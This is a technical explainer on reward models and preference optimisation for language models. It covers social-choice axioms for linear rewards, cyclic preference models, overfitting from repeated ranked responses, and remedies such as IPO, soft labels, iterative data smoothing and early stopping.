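Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine individual preferences, judge a voting method by the basic requirements it meets. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these requirements to reward models. Pareto optimality means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response must receive the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency means that if a ranking of the responses agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that ranking, the model must produce it.

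When each response can have any score, the Borda order satisfies Pareto optimality. If every rater places i above j, then in each rater's ranking i beats j and every response that j beats, so i's Borda total is higher. The 55/45 example shows that the Borda order violates majority consistency.

However, reward models cannot set each response's score independently. Ge and colleagues study rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, and prove that fitting them with the usual convex losses, including logistic and hinge, can violate both requirements. A response that everyone prefers can therefore receive the lower reward. Using only majority preferences restores majority consistency, but they prove that no linear method that uses only these preferences can always satisfy Pareto optimality. Their own method satisfies both by filling the ranking from the top, choosing at each step among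 responses that still allow every unanimous preference to hold.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with a single rater. In numbers that fit their example, the responses have features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01), and the rater's weights are (0.5, 1). The rater's scores are 0.5 for a, 0 for b and 0.005 for c, so the rater ranks c above b. If the reward's weights are limited to a total length of 1, almost all of the loss depends on the gaps between a and the other two responses, so the weights that minimise it are close to (1, 0). These weights widen those gaps but rank c below b.

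When several raters disagree about a pair, their opposing labels have the same effect without an explicit limit. The loss then penalises large gaps in either direction, which restricts how large the weights can grow.

More flexible models do not remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality and majority consistency can both fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, though majority consistency can still fail. These proofs use specially constructed cases and do not show how often large reward models violate unanimous preferences.

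In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often learned rewards reverse majority preferences in real rankings. In their data, groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model wrote on a topic for debate. They sampled 500 questions at a time and fitted linear rewards to 768 features of each statement. The usual Bradley–Terry loss reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences. Their method, which penalises such reversals directly, reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%.

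A linear reward could therefore have matched most of the majority preferences, but minimising the Bradley–Terry loss did not produce such a reward. The percentages refer to the preferences used for fitting, so they do not show which method would do better on new questions. The experiment also doesn't separate violations caused by the Borda rule from those caused by the linear form.

### Preference models without a single score

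A model can represent cycles if it predicts the outcome of each pair directly. Such a model usually takes both responses as input together, so comparing K responses requires a separate pass for each pair. Its prediction can also change with the order of the responses.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version, response i has the vector (x_i, y_i), and the model predicts

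P(i beats j) = σ(x_i · y_j − y_i · x_j).

Swapping the responses changes the sign inside σ, so the two probabilities always add to 1. If y is the same positive constant for every response, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry with scores proportional to x. The model can represent the earlier cycle with A, B and C equally spaced around a circle of radius about 0.9. It then predicts that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Vectors with more components can represent any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and K responses still need only K forward passes.

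Zhang and colleagues report that this model achieved near-perfect accuracy on a test of cyclic preferences, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. Their model also scored higher on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. The cyclic test confirms that the model's extra flexibility lets it capture cyclic preferences, but does not measure how often they occur in ordinary preference data.

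Correctly predicting a cycle does not determine which response a policy should produce. Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. For the equal cycle, that policy produces each response a third of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy note that the method matches a voting rule from 1984 called maximal lotteries. In the 55/45 example, the Nash policy always produces A, which 45% of raters rank last, whereas the all-pairs loss favours B.

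## Overfitting to repeated responses and to certain labels

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data but gets worse on new data. The all-pairs loss can cause this even if labellers agree. When a list's pairs are scattered through training, the model updates on the same responses many times and can memorise them. Also, when every pair has a fixed winner, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner's and loser's scores grows, so training treats each preference as certain.

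### Repeated responses in InstructGPT

The best-known case of overfitting to repeated responses is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 training prompts, which would give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on the lengths of the lists. When the team shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. The team stopped the overfitting by treating all of a prompt's pairs as a single batch element.

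The InstructGPT team describe the resulting validation accuracy and loss as "much improved", but give no figures for either method alongside this claim. They report that reward models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training group with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. These figures measure how well the models generalise to new labellers, so they can't be used to judge the effect of batching.

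The team attributes the overfitting to repetition. When the pairs are shuffled, each of a prompt's K responses can take part in up to K−1 separate updates, so with nine responses, one pass over the data can update the model on each response eight times. Their reward models tended to overfit on a second pass, and repetition within a pass has the same effect.

Suppose A is the best response in its list. An update on A and B raises A's score partly through features that good responses share, such as answering the question, and partly through details that only A has, such as an unusual phrase. When A later appears with C, the model can use those details to recognise A. Because A wins all of its pairs, memorising it lowers the training loss every time but does not help with new responses. If all the pairs are in one batch, the model computes every score gap before it updates, so it cannot use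 what it memorised from one pair to predict another.

Grouping the pairs also reduces the number of updates. With 64 examples per batch, 33,000 lists of nine responses take about 516 updates if each list is one example, and about 18,600 if each pair is. Part of the improvement could therefore come from shorter training. Separating the two effects would require comparing grouped and shuffled pairs after equal amounts of training.

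### How much information the pairs contain

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain much less information than 36 independent comparisons. Suppose the nine responses are equally good, so their order is random. Each response is in eight comparisons. If these were independent coin tosses, its number of wins would have a variance of 8 · 1/4 = 2. In a random ranking, every number of wins from 0 to 8 is equally likely, so the variance is (9² − 1)/12 ≈ 6.67. Extreme results are more common because a response that beats another response probably ranks high, so it probably beats the others.

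With nine responses and all scores equal, the negative gradient for a response's score is its number of wins minus 4. The gradient noise therefore has 3.33 times the variance it would have with independent comparisons, so the 36 pairs determine the scores only as precisely as 36/3.33 = 10.8 independent comparisons would. By the same calculation, the six pairs from four responses are equivalent to 3.6 independent comparisons. Most of the shortfall is unavoidable, because even the list likelihood, which uses all the information in the ranking, gets the equivalent of only 12.3 independent comparisons from nine responses.

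A similar limit applies to measuring the loss itself. Statisticians call an average over all pairs from a set of independent items a U-statistic, and Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008) used U-statistics to analyse ranking losses. Suppose the K responses to a prompt are independent samples, and let ρ be the correlation between the losses of two pairs that share a response. The standard variance formula then implies that all the pairs together are worth

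(K(K−1)/2) / (1 + 2(K−2)ρ)

independent pairs. Here ρ can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2:

| ρ | Four responses (6 pairs) | Nine responses (36 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

This calculation covers only the choice of responses to one prompt. If some prompts are harder than others, all the pairs from one prompt tend to have high or low losses together, even those that share no response. Using more prompts can remove this variation, unlike using more responses per prompt.

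Because the pairs overlap so much, leaving some out removes a smaller share of the information than of the pairs. With nine responses and ρ = 0.25, a random half of the pairs is equivalent to 6.7 independent pairs and a random quarter to 5, compared with 8 for the full set. If developers shuffle the pairs, using fewer also reduces the number of repeated updates.

### Leaving out implied pairs

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) left out pairs for this reason in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They asked scientists to rate five AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model only on pairs of hypotheses that were adjacent in rating order, so five hypotheses with different ratings gave four pairs instead of ten. When they added the pairs implied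 by these, accuracy was close to 90% on the training data but below 60% on test data. With adjacent pairs only, their biology model reached 62% to 69% on test data, depending on the quality rated.

This result fits the repetition explanation, because each hypothesis appears in four pairs when all ten pairs are included, but in one or two when only neighbours are paired. However, part of the difference between training and test accuracy may arise because the test pairs were harder. Bao and colleagues also removed implied pairs from their main test set, which left the pairs closest in quality and hardest to predict. The added training pairs were further apart in quality and probably easier.

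Training only on neighbouring pairs gives biased scores if rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, as shown earlier. Putting all of a list's pairs in one batch avoids both this bias and the repeated updates within a pass, so it is the better option when memory allows.

Repeated responses can also distort evaluation. If A–B and B–C are in the training data and A–C is in the validation data, a model can predict the validation pair from what it has memorised. Developers therefore need to hold out whole prompts, keeping all the pairs from each prompt together. The InstructGPT team went further and split their data by user, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and validation data.

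### Certain labels and unbounded gaps

Grouping the pairs does not limit the gaps. If a model orders every pair in a list correctly, doubling all the scores doubles every gap and lowers the logistic loss, so no finite scores minimise the loss and the gaps keep growing, though more and more slowly. For a single pair with freely adjustable scores and a fixed step size, a large gap grows by only about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in the number of updates.

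*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO has the same best policy as an objective that maximises the average of log(p/(1−p)), minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Here p is the probability that the policy's response beats one from the policy that supplied the training data. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the logarithm by 0.41, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it by 2.31. At p = 1 the logarithm is infinite, so no finite penalty can balance it.

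As shown earlier, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by (p/(1−p))^(1/β), where p is now the share of labellers who prefer the first:

| Share who prefer the first response | Factor with β = 1 | Factor with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 58 |
| 80% | 4 | about 1 million |
| 99% | 99 | about 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model in every row except the last. When the preference is certain, the best policy never produces the losing response, whatever β is.

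The labels for a pair can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three independent labels all agree 52% of the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the last row of the table describes most of their pairs. Shared parameters can keep the gaps moderate when similar prompts have conflicting labels, but if the model has enough capacity to fit every label separately, nothing in the loss stops the gaps from growing.

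Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the original two-stage procedure can be more robust than DPO because it trains a separate reward model. When a label is certain, the ideal rewards are infinite, but in practice a reward model learns finite ones, partly because developers regularise it. The penalty in the second stage can then balance those rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

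One experiment tested the argument on three abstract responses instead of a language model. The training data contained each pair from the ranking A, B, C once, so the loss was the all-pairs loss on a list of three. Each run had 18,000 updates, and each setting was repeated ten times. DPO moved almost all the probability to A with every β tried. Language models share parameters across prompts and train for far fewer passes over the data, so the experiment shows the result DPO approaches with long training, but not how close an ordinary run gets to it.

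### IPO and its target gap

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, maximises the average of p itself instead of log(p/(1−p)), minus the same penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a certain win adds only a limited amount. In the notation used here, the loss for a pair is

(log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) − 1/(2β))²,

where y₁ is the preferred response. The loss is zero when the difference in log-ratios equals 1/(2β), or equivalently when the gap in implicit reward is 1/2, and a larger gap raises it again. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one always wins, the best IPO policy produces the winner 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 0.1. DPO's best policy produces it 100% of the time in both cases.

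In a longer list, the pairs cannot all have the same target gap. If A scores c above B and B scores c above C, then A scores 2c above C. The squared loss settles on a compromise. For responses ranked 1 to K, setting the derivative of Σ(s_i − s_j − c)² to zero for each score gives

Σ(s_i − s_j) = c · (K + 1 − 2i), summed over all j other than i,

because response i wins K−i pairs and loses i−1. If we shift the scores so that they add up to zero, the left-hand side equals K · s_i. The solution is therefore

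s_i = c · (K + 1 − 2i)/K,

so neighbouring responses are 2c/K apart, and the best and worst are 2c(K−1)/K apart. With β = 0.1, the best policy changes the odds between responses by these factors, relative to the reference model:

| Responses in the list | Neighbouring gap | Factor for neighbours | Factor for best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | c | 148 | 148 |
| 4 | 0.5c | 12 | 1,800 |
| 9 | 0.22c | 3 | 7,300 |

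At the same β, a longer list thus narrows the gap between neighbours and widens the gap between the first and last responses. Developers who switch from pairs to lists of nine would have to divide β by 4.5 to keep the same gap between neighbours. They could also make each pair's target proportional to the distance between its responses in the ranking, so that all the targets could be met at once.

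IPO's objective itself specifies this compromise. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, note that the squared loss leads to scores that follow each response's average probability of winning. These are Borda scores, and in a ranking without ties they fall in equal steps. IPO therefore shares the Borda order's weakness that adding a near-copy of one response can change how the others compare.

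*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from its value under the reference model. Even with a bounded gap, both responses can become less probable together, as in likelihood displacement.

The target can also be too small to correct the reference model's order. Chen and colleagues prove that a model with zero IPO loss on a pair still gives the rejected response the higher probability if the reference model's log-probability for it exceeds that of the preferred response by more than 1/(2β). With β = 0.1, this limit is 5. For neighbours in a list of nine, the compromise lowers it to 1.1, far less than the differences that response length alone can create.

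IPO suits data in which the winner is fixed. In machine translation, *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) uses IPO's squared loss for this reason, but adds an imitation term and drops the reference model. If labels are noisy and each pair has many of them, the logistic loss is minimised at finite gaps, so replacing it helps less.

### Other penalties that limit the gap

IPO is one of several ways to stop the gap from growing. Tang and colleagues show that DPO, IPO and the ranking part of SLiC all apply a convex function to the gap, and that other functions from research on classification can take its place. They call this family Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO). The functions differ most in what they do to a pair that is already in the right order. In the table, a positive push widens the gap and a negative one narrows it:

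| Penalty | Push at gap 0 | At gap 1 | At gap 3 | At gap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic: log(1 + exp(−gap)) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Exponential: exp(−gap) | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Hinge: max(0, 1 − gap) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic: max(0, 1 − gap)² | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared: (gap − 1)² | 2 | 0 | −4 | −18 |

The squared penalty here is IPO with a target gap of 1 instead of 1/2, so the same β allows twice the change in log-odds. Implementations of IPO may use either version.

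In an abstract example with certain preferences, the last three penalties kept the policy closer to the reference model, while the others tended to concentrate all the probability on one response. The hinge and the truncated quadratic have an advantage for ranked lists because they require only a minimum gap, which every pair in a list can satisfy at once. The squared penalty instead pulls the best and worst responses back towards each other.

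These differences mattered less for language models. Tang and colleagues trained policies with several penalties and found that performance rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model, with similar trade-offs for each penalty. Performance on a summarisation task was also similar once they had tuned β for each penalty. A bounded penalty removes the theoretical problem with certain labels, but a well-tuned logistic loss can do about as well in practice.

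### Soft labels

Another remedy keeps the logistic loss and changes the labels. A soft label treats the observed winner as better with probability 1 − ε instead of 1:

L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(gap) − ε · log σ(−gap).

The push on the pair is now 1 − ε − σ(gap), which reaches zero when the gap is log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that IPO can be derived as a soft-label method with an unusual loss, and argues that soft labels with the ordinary logistic loss are enough to restore the reference model's influence.

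As with IPO, the pairs in a list cannot all meet one fixed target. With four responses and ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the three gaps between neighbouring responses are about 1.35, 1.19 and 1.35, instead of 2.2 each. All the gaps are finite, but they depend only on ε and the length of the list, not on how much better one response is than another.

If a reward model supplied the ranking, developers can use its scores r to give each pair a more informative label, σ(r_i − r_j). The best gap for that pair is then r_i − r_j, and these gaps are compatible with one another across the whole list. The trained model therefore recovers the reward model's scores, as it would with the Gumbel noise described earlier, but without the random variation.

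Soft labels limit how far the model can separate the responses, but it can still reach the target gap by memorising details of the training responses. Repeating responses within a pass therefore remains a problem.

### Iterative data smoothing

A fixed ε weakens reliable and unreliable labels equally. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) instead uses the model to adjust each label during training. The paper illustrates the problem with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of responses 1 and 2, but only one of responses 1 and 3. Response 3 wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, minimising the logistic loss makes its learned reward infinitely higher than response 1's, and a policy that picks the response with the highest learned reward will always choose it.

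Zhu and colleagues also explain why very short training works. The first update from equal scores is proportional to each response's wins minus its losses, which is about +460 for response 1, −460 for response 2, and either +1 or −1 for response 3. Response 1 therefore leads whichever way response 3's only comparison went. But in a complete ranking, every response is in K−1 comparisons, so the first step does not protect against a wrong label in this way.

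Iterative data smoothing starts with a label of 1 for each observed winner. After each pass over the data, it moves the label towards the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − λ) · old label + λ · σ(gap).

In the experiments with language models, λ was 0.7. The effect after the first pass depends on how well the model already predicts the pair:

| Gap after the first pass | Model's prediction | New label | Gap that fits the new label |
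|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.49 | −0.05 |

A label stays close to certain if the rest of the data support the preference, but weakens if the model cannot predict it. In the last row, the label no longer favours the observed winner. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but it can also erase correct labels that are hard for the model to predict.

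Zhu and colleagues tested the method on reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They took pairs of chat responses and sampled new labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, treating its scores as the true rewards. The reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data with the usual loss, but with smoothing, the loss on new data kept falling until training converged.

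They then trained a 125-million-parameter policy on the rewards from the best checkpoint of each method. With the usual loss, the true reward began to decline after a few thousand steps, but with smoothing it kept rising. On a summarisation dataset, the usual loss caused much less overfitting, although the methods' policies still differed clearly in true reward. Smoothing therefore appears to help with repeated passes as well as with certain labels. The models are small, and the generated labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly, which real labels may not.

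Zhu and colleagues extend the method to ranked lists by giving each pair its own soft label, but they did not test this version. Their printed formula has the same probability in both terms, so the label would cancel out. The second term should contain the probability of the opposite outcome, as in the soft-label loss above.

Extending the list likelihood is harder. A simple version gives a label to each draw in the Plackett–Luce formula, but it does not reduce to the pairwise method when there are two responses. The version that does needs a label for every possible ranking, which means 24 labels for four responses and 362,880 for nine, compared with six and 36 for the all-pairs loss.

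Smoothing also cannot continue indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues prove that the labels and scores both stop changing only when every label is 1/2 and all responses have equal scores. The method works because it learns well-supported preferences before their labels approach 1/2, so it depends on how fast the scores and labels change and on when training ends. A variant that weights each pair by the model's confidence has the true scores as a possible end point, but it performed worse in preliminary experiments and also overfitted.

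### When to stop training

Early stopping limits both problems, because it leaves less time to memorise responses and ends training while the gaps are still moderate. The simplest version is to train for a single pass over the data. For a reward model trained on ranked lists, this works as intended only if all of a list's pairs share a batch. Otherwise, each response in a list of K can receive up to K−1 updates in one pass.

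β still affects a DPO run that stops early, even though it has no effect on the final policy when preferences are certain. Consider two responses with freely adjustable log-probabilities. Once the gap in implicit reward is large, it grows slowly, and the difference in log-ratios is that gap divided by β. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model at any realistic stopping point. This helps explain why tuning β worked well for Tang and colleagues despite the theoretical problem.

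Choosing which measurement to use for stopping is harder. The loss on new data can rise because a few confident predictions are badly wrong, even while the model is ordering more pairs correctly. Similarly, when the InstructGPT team trained their policy to imitate written demonstrations, its validation loss began to rise after one pass, but more passes improved both its reward-model scores and people's ratings, so they trained for 16. By contrast, in the DPO experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, the win rate fell while the loss on new data was still improving. Developers therefore need to judge a policy's generated text at several points in training as well as track the loss.
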